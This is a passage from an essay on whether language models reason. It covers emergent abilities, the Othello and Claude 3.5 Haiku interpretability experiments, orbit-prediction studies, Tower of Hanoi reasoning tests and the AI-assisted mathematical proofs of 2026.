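A better reply is to find jumps that remain under measures without a cut-off. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested three models repeatedly during training. On some exams, scores stayed near chance until the model's loss on ordinary text fell below a certain value, after which the scores rose. The same turning point appeared when they measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer. But Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that compared thousands of published models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any.

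In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile such results. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained hundreds of networks that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle the longer numbers and those that had not. No network below a minimum size succeeded, but above it the proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trains only one network at each size, which is all most developers can afford, may therefore see performance jump suddenly or rise gradually, depending on the random seeds.

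The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, so the difference between them was real. But a real difference may still be uninteresting. In another experiment, they reset part of a small language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and exam questions. Some of the resulting models scored close to zero, worse than guessing, because they had not learned to reply in multiple-choice format, and learning that format accounted for much of the "breakthrough" on the exam.

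In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a network when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once. For most of training, it gave the right token hardly any probability. Then, between two consecutive saved copies, that probability rose sharply.

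At the same point, several attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to following clear patterns. One head attended to the preceding token, and another located what to copy. To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues imposed the patterns from the later copy of the model on the earlier copy, without changing its weights. With the patterns of 16 heads in place, the earlier copy could do most of what the later one could. Larger models learned the patterns sooner on average, and some runs of the smallest models never learned them.

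This is good evidence that some abilities appear suddenly and that the cause is inside the network. But it comes from very simple tasks and models with at most 410 million weights, so it doesn't show that the jumps Wei and colleagues reported had the same kind of cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives another reason to expect real thresholds. It describes a retrieval puzzle that a network can't solve without enough layers, because each layer can do only part of the search.

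Even a real jump in ability may have nothing to do with reasoning. Berti and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues trained models on web pages mixed with a small share of invented biographies. If the share was too small, the models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above a certain share, or a certain model size, memorisation rose sharply. The transition also appeared when the researchers measured it by loss.

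### Learning from examples in the prompt

Some researchers accept that larger models do better but attribute most of the improvement to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, tested models from four families on 22 tasks. According to Berti and colleagues, when Lu's team removed the examples from the prompt, only two tasks still showed emergence, one about Hindu mythology, which depends on memory, and one about the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language explain the rest.

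In 2024 TU Darmstadt, which led the study, announced it under the headline "Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all", a broader conclusion than the experiments support. The models needed examples to do the tasks, but a person who has never seen a crossword needs a few examples too, and we don't conclude that solving one takes no thought. If we explain many abilities by a more general one, we still have to explain the general one. If a model can find the rule behind a few pairs of numbers, in-context learning may itself be a kind of inference. The models in the study are also old now, and later ones answer difficult science questions without being shown how.

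### Abilities that nobody trained for

The cybersecurity skill of Claude Mythos Preview is a newer example of an unplanned ability, and it doesn't rely on graphs of model size against score. Anthropic announced the model in 2026 but kept it from general release, partly because this skill was so strong. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for cybersecurity, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

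Nobody set out to teach the model to break into computers, but its ability to do so is only partly surprising. People who are good at programming and at working alone on long problems often make good hackers, and text about security is easy to find online. GPT-3's ability to add is similar. Its developers didn't write a lesson on arithmetic, but the web is full of sums. When people say that a model wasn't trained for something, they usually mean that its developers didn't have it in mind, which tells us about the developers' plans but little about how the model does it.

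### "More is different"

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that most of this debate misuses the word "emergence". They start from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the basic laws of physics. But he argued that large collections of particles have properties that we can't understand just by extrapolating from a few particles, so each level of complexity needs its own research and concepts.

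Krakauer and colleagues make this more exact with coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed variables with a few that still predict what the system will do. An engineer predicting how water will flow through a pipe can use pressure and density and ignore the positions of individual molecules, because once she has those quantities, the molecular details add almost nothing to her prediction. On this view, a property is emergent only if the system has become organised in a way that makes such a shorter description possible. The property doesn't have to be surprising or appear suddenly. The theory of fluids, for example, doesn't depend on fluids doing anything abrupt.

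Suppose researchers found a quantity inside a language model that worked like the "1" a schoolchild carries from one column to the next. If they could predict the model's answer to any sum from the digits and this quantity, without looking at billions of weights, the model's ability to add would be emergent in the strict sense. If the model instead relied on thousands of unrelated shortcuts, the ability would not be emergent, no matter how suddenly the model's addition scores had risen.

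Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of order. In physics and chemistry, large numbers of simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce something complicated. They call this "knowledge-out" emergence. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, though nothing designed or selected it to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system draws its order from a rich environment, as organisms, brains and economies do. Language models fall into this second category because training adjusts every weight to fit an enormous amount of human writing.

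This makes emergence harder to establish. If language already contains a fairly complete description of the world, or works as a kind of programming language, training may simply have copied the structure of the text into the network piece by piece. Good answers alone can't rule this out, so Krakauer and colleagues want to see what has happened inside. They say that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

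1. **Scaling.** Adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly at some point, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
3. **Compression.** The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
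4. **Novel bases.** It discovers a small set of building blocks, a sort of internal alphabet, from which it can put together the regularities in its data.
5. **Generalisation.** What it acquires on one task also lets it solve different ones.

They find the evidence for language models suggestive but incomplete. Jumps in benchmark scores do little to establish criticality. A physicist who freezes water varies only the temperature, whereas the "scale" of a model includes billions of interacting weights and a vast body of text. A half-written program may also do nothing until someone adds the last loop, but its sudden success wouldn't make it emergent. They are more interested in a 2023 study by Angelica Chen and colleagues, in which a language model's loss dropped sharply as it acquired an internal structure for syntax. The Othello model's internal board also interests them more, though they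 question how compact it is.

Some newer evidence comes closer to what they ask for. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found are few, and transferring them transfers the ability. Berti and colleagues also describe work by Yang and colleagues on puzzles such as continuing a pattern of the form ABA. Heads in the early layers turned the tokens into abstract variables, heads in the middle layers continued the pattern in those variables, and later heads turned the result back into a token. A simple decoder identified which variable a token stood for more than 98% of the time, even with tokens it had never seen. Small GPT-2 models lacked clear versions of the first set of heads and did badly at the puzzles. These findings look like compression and an internal alphabet, and perhaps generalisation too. But Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 emergent abilities, and Berti and colleagues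 say that nobody has checked most of them for a mechanism of this kind.

### Capability and intelligence

If a model's abilities meet these conditions, Krakauer and colleagues would credit it with emergent capabilities, but not yet with emergent intelligence. They take intelligence to mean using coarse-grained ideas internally to solve a broad range of problems quickly and with little effort. In their example, a physicist who understands the inverse square law for gravity can apply it, with small changes, to electric charge and sound. They sum this up as "less is more," meaning that an intelligent system explains more and more with a small number of ideas, while a merely capable one keeps adding ideas.

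They compare language models to calculators, which have outdone people at arithmetic for over a century without being intelligent. They write that a gifted mathematician is not a vast assembly of calculators and often calculates rather badly. They see little reason to expect intelligence from language models, because developers have trained them to do well on benchmarks rather than to be efficient. They also cite Anthropic's researchers, who found massive complexity behind a model's responses even in simple cases.

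The calculator is a good argument for part of this definition. It is excellent at arithmetic but can't adapt that ability to anything else, and most people would hesitate to call it intelligent. But it doesn't support the efficiency requirement, because a pocket calculator is extremely efficient. It uses a little solar power to do instantly what takes a mathematician several minutes. For the claim that intelligence must also be fast and use few resources, Krakauer and colleagues rely mainly on how we talk about clever people and on the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds a similar view. That part of the definition is closer to a stipulation. It is useful for comparing how systems learn, but critics who define intelligence by what a system can do have been given little reason to accept it.

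People do very well by this standard when it is applied to energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, or roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years, while David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. But this comparison counts only the energy used after birth, when the brain already has a structure that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. A student who learns the inverse square law in an afternoon also relies on Newton's work and ten years of school. If we leave out what it took to prepare the student, we could also leave out pretraining and ask how efficiently the finished model learns something new. A model that picks up a rule from three examples would then look fairly efficient. Krakauer and colleagues could reply that evolution is not part of a person's own learning, whereas pretraining is part of the model's. That is a reasonable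 place to start counting, but there are others.

Human learning also counts against Krakauer and colleagues' remark that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. If a child's grasp of number can be emergent after years of arithmetic drills at school, training alone can't rule out that a model's is too. Krakauer and colleagues accept that systems shaped by a rich environment can show emergence, so their remark should probably apply only to abilities that training has copied into a model without compression.

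Krakauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and monkeys learned by trial and error which symbols went together in each of two contexts, and groups of neurons came to represent the context. People could develop the same neural arrangement within minutes if someone explained the task to them. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated this in a language model. Models do follow a new rule as soon as a user states it, and their internal vectors change when they do. It would be worth testing whether a stated rule produces the same internal arrangement as one the model has learned from many examples.

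They also apply a more generous standard to people. They call everyday psychology a successful coarse-grained theory because we can often predict what others will do from their beliefs and desires, without knowing anything about their neurons. We can also predict what chatbots will do, though less reliably, by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. If successful prediction is evidence of a higher level of organisation in people, it should be at least weak evidence of one in models.

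### What an emergence claim can establish

An ability that nobody planned doesn't necessarily involve thought. Nobody planned the voltage in a quartz crystal, and Gu and colleagues' models made a sudden leap at a task that only involved memorising biographies. Developers' surprise at an ability is not a fact about how the model works, but an unexpected ability is still a good reason to investigate the model, and it may be a good reason to worry about the next one.

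Training a model to have an ability also doesn't count against that ability being a form of thought. Law schools deliberately teach students to tell a binding precedent from a passing remark, and a graduate who does this well is still thinking. Likewise, when developers reward a model for correct proofs, its skill at proofs becomes less surprising but no less like reasoning.

Evidence of a new internal organisation is more relevant, because a functionalist needs to know what a model's states do before calling any of them beliefs. But a mechanism can be new, compact and causally effective without being much of a thought. For example, the attention patterns that let a Pythia model repeat a sequence have all three properties, yet they only copy from earlier in the text.

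## What a model trained on prediction has inside it

The "stochastic parrots" paper denied that a language model's text is based on any model of the world. If that is right, prediction training teaches a network only statistics about which words go together. The alternative is that the network also learns to represent what the words describe, because this helps it predict them. Good answers don't show which view is correct, since either kind of network might write the same sentence. But researchers can also record any number a network computes and change it during the calculation.

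### Reading activations and changing them

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while it processes a text. To find out whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, researchers run the model on thousands of sentences and record the activations. They then train a much smaller program, called a probe, to tell singular from plural using only the recordings. If the probe is right about sentences it didn't train on, the activations carried the information. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they only multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results.

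Lennart Bürger and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, as it read true and false statements. Their probe could tell which were true with 94% accuracy. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), who describe the experiment in *Understanding Large Language Models*, conclude that the model determines whether a statement is true in its early and middle layers, even if it later gives a wrong answer. A probe can't establish that much, because activations can carry information that has no effect on what the model writes. Similarly, a dentist can estimate your age from an X-ray of your teeth, but you don't use your teeth to work out how old you are.

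To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change its activations while it is running and watch the output. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Karim Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. But erasing information can also harm performance in ways that don't show the model was using it. Replacing one value with another is more convincing if it produces exactly the output that matches the new value.

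### The Othello experiments

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, because a board is small enough to check square by square. Two players take turns placing discs, one playing black and the other white, on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs some distance away, which may have changed several times.

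*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained small GPT-style networks on lists of Othello moves such as "E3" and "D6". The vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move (the four centre squares are full from the start). The lists contained no description of the board, of which squares are adjacent, such as C4 and C5, or of the discs' colours. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games. Another learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, which contain no strategy, so predicting them well depends entirely on distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones.

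Given the beginning of a new game, the version trained on random games chose an illegal next move in 0.01% of cases. The championship version did so in 5.17% of cases, and the same network did so in 93.29% before training. To check that the network hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. On games it had never seen, this version chose an illegal move in only 0.02% of cases.

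Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying at least 20% of squares, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares in the best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% on the untrained network, which also passes on traces of the move list. The low error rate must therefore come mostly from the network's training, rather than from the probe working out the board from those traces.

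Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The network represents pieces as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white, so the labels swap every turn. This scheme is sensible because the rules are the same for both players. A linear probe trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time, or about one wrong square for every four boards.

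None of this shows that the network uses its board. To test that, Li and colleagues gave the network part of a game, then adjusted its activations until the probe read one square differently, such as a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also draw on information from before the edit. They did not change the list of moves. If the network was using the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board.

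They measured this by counting mistakes. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Nanda and colleagues used the same measure but made a much simpler edit, adding a single vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer.

| Edit | Average mistakes without the edit | Average mistakes with the edit |
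|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: one square, in positions that can occur | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: one square, in positions that can't occur | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: one disc changes sides | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: one disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues: edits in the second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The results for positions that no legal sequence of moves can produce are especially informative, because the network can't have been recalling what usually follows in similar games. The simpler edit also answers a possible worry about the first experiment, that adjusting activations until a probe's reading changes might disturb many other things. Baldwin (2024) later repeated the edits with nearly perfect results in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*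 (2023) describes similar effects in a network with only four layers and one attention head per layer.

Krakauer and colleagues write that there was "only weak evidence" that the network's internal board was responsible for its predictions. They cite no source for this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the numbers above. If editing one square cuts the mistakes from 2.7 to 0.1, the board has a large effect on the predictions.

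A milder version of their claim would be right. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network had often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could first read the whole board correctly. It probably has other ways of finding legal moves late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal anyway. But the edits still worked in those positions, so the network's representation of the board is still one of the causes of its predictions there.

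### A bag of heuristics

Researchers who took the network apart in 2024 found no single method for turning a list of moves into a board. One artificial neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is often right, because a disc on A4 tends to capture its neighbours, and when it is wrong, later layers usually correct it. But the network doesn't apply the same rule a row further down, although anyone who understood the game would. The researchers' best guess was that the network is a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules of thumb, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a more general method.

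This makes the network a poor example of the compression that Krakauer and colleagues look for, but it doesn't show that the network lacks a board. The network uses the rules to compute its board, and the edits changed that board directly, bypassing the rules. The network's design may also explain why it relies on these rules. A person would update the board after every move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this kind would need one layer for each move in the longest game to do the same. This one has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

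Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious version of the objection in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* If a network has a model of the board, it should be able to learn new tasks that depend on the board from a few examples. To test this, they assigned each Othello board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained networks on a small number of examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer for games that reach the same board by different moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network already trained on Othello scored 0.70, while one that had never seen the game scored 0.71.

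In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to write out the whole board. It often put discs in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They concluded that networks often recover just enough of the board to calculate the legal moves.

These results don't contradict the editing experiments. Many touch typists can't say where the letters are on a blank keyboard, although their fingers go to the right places. Similarly, the network uses its board to predict moves but can't readily use it for other purposes. This limitation matters if we want to call the board a belief, because people can use the same belief for almost anything. Believing that the shop is shut, for example, affects where you walk, what you tell your neighbour and what you have for dinner.

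### A rhyme, a state capital and a sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model that Anthropic released in October 2024, learned from ordinary language, unlike an Othello network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar structures in it. Most of a model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers traced which features affected which others and drew a simplified wiring diagram. Because the diagram described the stand-in, they checked it by changing the features in the original model.

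The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". So the answer depended on an intermediate step that the model never wrote down, not just on a set phrase it had learned. The researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, and the model used both routes at once.

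In another experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. The planned word also affected the words before it, such as "like" in "like a starving rabbit". A model trained to predict the next token can evidently prepare for a token several words away.

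Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and it used many of the same features in all three languages. When they replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. Anthropic also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. These shared features are hard to describe as knowledge of which words occur together, because the French and Chinese words for "small" rarely occur near the English one.

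The results for addition are less tidy. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92, and another to look up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95, without the carrying a schoolchild would do. At least one of these heuristics also works outside written sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model was in effect adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

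Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, perhaps because the model doesn't always plan or because their features missed the plan. They published the successes, which they call a biased sample, and they estimate that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also can't explain why attention heads attend to one token and not another, and an important step in finding opposites depended on that. Some edits also had to be unnaturally strong, such as activating the synonym features at six times their normal level.

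Because of these limits, the experiments can't show how often the model takes intermediate steps or plans ahead, but they can show that it sometimes does, since that requires only one good case. Keller and Eisenmann reviewed the field in July 2026 and found that researchers using its methods could still explain only a narrow range of abilities, prompts and neurons. For instance, when researchers had GPT-4 describe what the neurons in the much older GPT-2 respond to, the descriptions were accurate for more than 1,000 neurons but not for the vast majority.

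### Orbits without gravity

The best evidence that accurate prediction can go with a poor grasp of the world comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, which depends on their masses and the distance between them:

force ∝ (mass of sun × mass of planet) / distance²

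Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learned to predict orbits would get as far as Newton. They simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote each one as a list of positions at regular intervals, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions match the true values, and 1 is a perfect match.)

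They then trained the network a little further to estimate the force on each planet. For our own solar system they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it estimated the rest poorly. Next they trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its answers. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different laws of gravity, all of them nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, distances and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

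So a network can predict a system extremely well without learning the law that governs it. This is a good reason to distrust any argument that a language model must understand the world because it predicts text well. But a network that hasn't learned Newton's law could still have some other model of the orbits, as Kepler did before Newton.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) pursued this possibility in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained and found that it represented positions only roughly. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the network began training with no information that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. Training never fully corrected this. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came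 out as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate representation of distance, the network had little chance of discovering a law that depends on it.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added some noise to the training data so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. When a network received up to 100 earlier positions, probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. When a network received only the last two positions, probes could read the forces with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. The networks given more positions had ended up with something like Kepler's model, and they made better predictions than the networks given two, which had ended up with something like Newton's.

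A little physics makes the second result less surprising. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions already has everything in this formula except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. To predict well, it more or less has to compute the force. By shortening the network's memory, Liu and colleagues removed Kepler's solution and left Newton's. Their task was also easier than the original one, because all their planets orbited a sun of the same mass. They used only probes, so they haven't shown that the networks use the quantities the probes found, though it is hard to see how the network with two positions could predict well without using the force.

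Even so, their study changes what the original failure means, because what a network learns from prediction depends on how its data are presented and how much of the past it is given. A network that misses the deepest description of its world may still have learned a shallower one. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the Newtonian description would work in situations very different from the training data, but they didn't test this.

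### From representation to thought

The editing experiments refute the claim that prediction training can leave only statistics about words. The Othello network's board is itself statistical, since the network learned it from patterns in lists of moves. But if "statistics" can include a working model of a board, calling a language model statistical doesn't show that it lacks a model of the world.

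Other objections remain. Bender and Koller could point out that nothing connects the network's board with actual discs. If people played the same game with coins, or with no pieces at all, the lists of moves would be the same and so would the network. Searle would object that the man in his room could follow instructions to keep a chart of 64 squares, and use it to choose his next symbol, without ever learning that it was a chart of a game.

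A functionalist has more reason to be interested, because the experiments show what some internal states do. The state for E6 carries information about E6 and affects the next move accordingly, which is part of what a belief about E6 would do, but the network can use it for little else. The Texas features come closer to what Brandom requires of a concept, since they combine with a question about capitals to produce an answer that neither would produce alone. Goldstein and Levinstein, however, consider representing the world only part of having a mind.

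The experiments also don't show whether the step from Dallas to Texas is an inference. Gottlieb and colleagues could call it an association. Swapping the features shows that the step takes place, but not whether a reason could change it. Researchers could test this by giving a model good or bad evidence that a border change had put Dallas in Oklahoma, and checking whether only the good evidence weakened the Texas features.

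## What success and failure at reasoning show

Researchers can also study a model's reasoning from the outside, by looking at which problems it solves and which it gets wrong. Strangely, leading models in 2025 could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, yet their successors in 2026 produced proofs that mathematicians had wanted for decades.

### Kiwis and disks

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple altered school arithmetic problems in ways that should make no difference. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. When the researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, some models subtracted five, although size doesn't affect the count. The numbers in school problems are usually needed for the answer, so this is the kind of mistake we would expect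 from a model that had learned what solutions look like rather than how to find them.

A year later Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step, partly because a model may have met published exam questions during training. The best known is Tower of Hanoi. You have to move a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it:

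moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Each additional disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the solution. The last column below assumes that a model gets each move right with 99.9% probability and that its errors are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at ten per move | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
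| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost perfectly with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more they failed every time. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, but the models still failed at about the same number of disks.

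With ten disks, Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first error, but with twelve it went wrong before the fiftieth move. Yet the first 63 moves of the shortest solution for twelve disks are exactly the solution for six, a size below the point where its accuracy collapsed. Someone who had grasped the method would find those moves no harder in the twelve-disk puzzle than in the six-disk one.

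In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude failed the version with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models seldom saw versions with three or more pairs in training because they are rare on the web. If so, the models' success at Tower of Hanoi may have depended heavily on memory.

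### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) soon replied to *The Illusion of Thinking* with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. The reply pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the researchers had marked models down for not solving unsolvable puzzles. It added that the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, while listing the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes over 300,000. When asked instead for a short program that prints those moves, several models wrote a correct one.

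The correction about River Crossing is right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, along with Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. The output limit explains much less, because a list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, which fits easily. Lawsen suggests that models stop early because they judge the list too long, and one model wrote that it was stopping for that reason. But with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move at about move 40 of 255, and a model that had only stopped writing would not have made an illegal move. The program is weak evidence too, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could have recalled the answer.

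Random errors don't explain the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues turned off random sampling in DeepSeek-R1, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% when sampling was on.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer could hardly matter, but the model still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. Yet it solved River Crossing with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. This takes nearly 200 moves, which the model is unlikely to have memorised. It didn't need to, because one couple can ferry the others across, one couple at a time, however many there are. The model had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few routes work.

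These results suggest that the models could find a pattern and repeat it, but lost track of a position with many parts. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model. In the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, it made 22 correct moves, then put a large disk on a smaller one and carried on. After move 63 it wrote that all the disks had arrived. Seven disks need 127 moves, and 63 is the right number for six.

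Few people could dictate 255 moves without looking at the pegs. If someone who understands the method loses her place, we call it a failure of performance (what she does on one occasion), not of competence (what she is able to do). This distinction explains some of the models' errors, but it works less well when the prompt gives the model the current position and the model only has to write the next few moves. The puzzles therefore show that the models of 2025 were weak at carrying out long, exact procedures, but not at every kind of reasoning. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and the best evidence about the newer models comes from mathematics.

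### The mathematical results of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as dividing a network in two to cut as many links as possible. A standard fast method is guaranteed to cut at least 87.8% as many links as the best division would. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless fast methods can also solve a huge class of problems that almost everyone believes they can't solve.

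OpenAI attributed almost all the results to a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). People chose and stated the problems, and the model did the rest. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 results as full solutions. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. It published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much the wording helped with the others.

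On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude together proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it within a day. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof since 2000. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to pay, because it wrote the rules before anyone expected an AI to help.

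On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. If you rotate a ball, the points on its axis stay on the axis. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved rule for moving points around) similarly keeps some smaller part of such a space within itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) credits the paper and the formal proof to an internal Claude model, and says that Anthropic's researchers read the work, confirmed it and improved the presentation. This makes the result better evidence of what a model can do alone than the more famous proof, in which Alpöge had a larger part.

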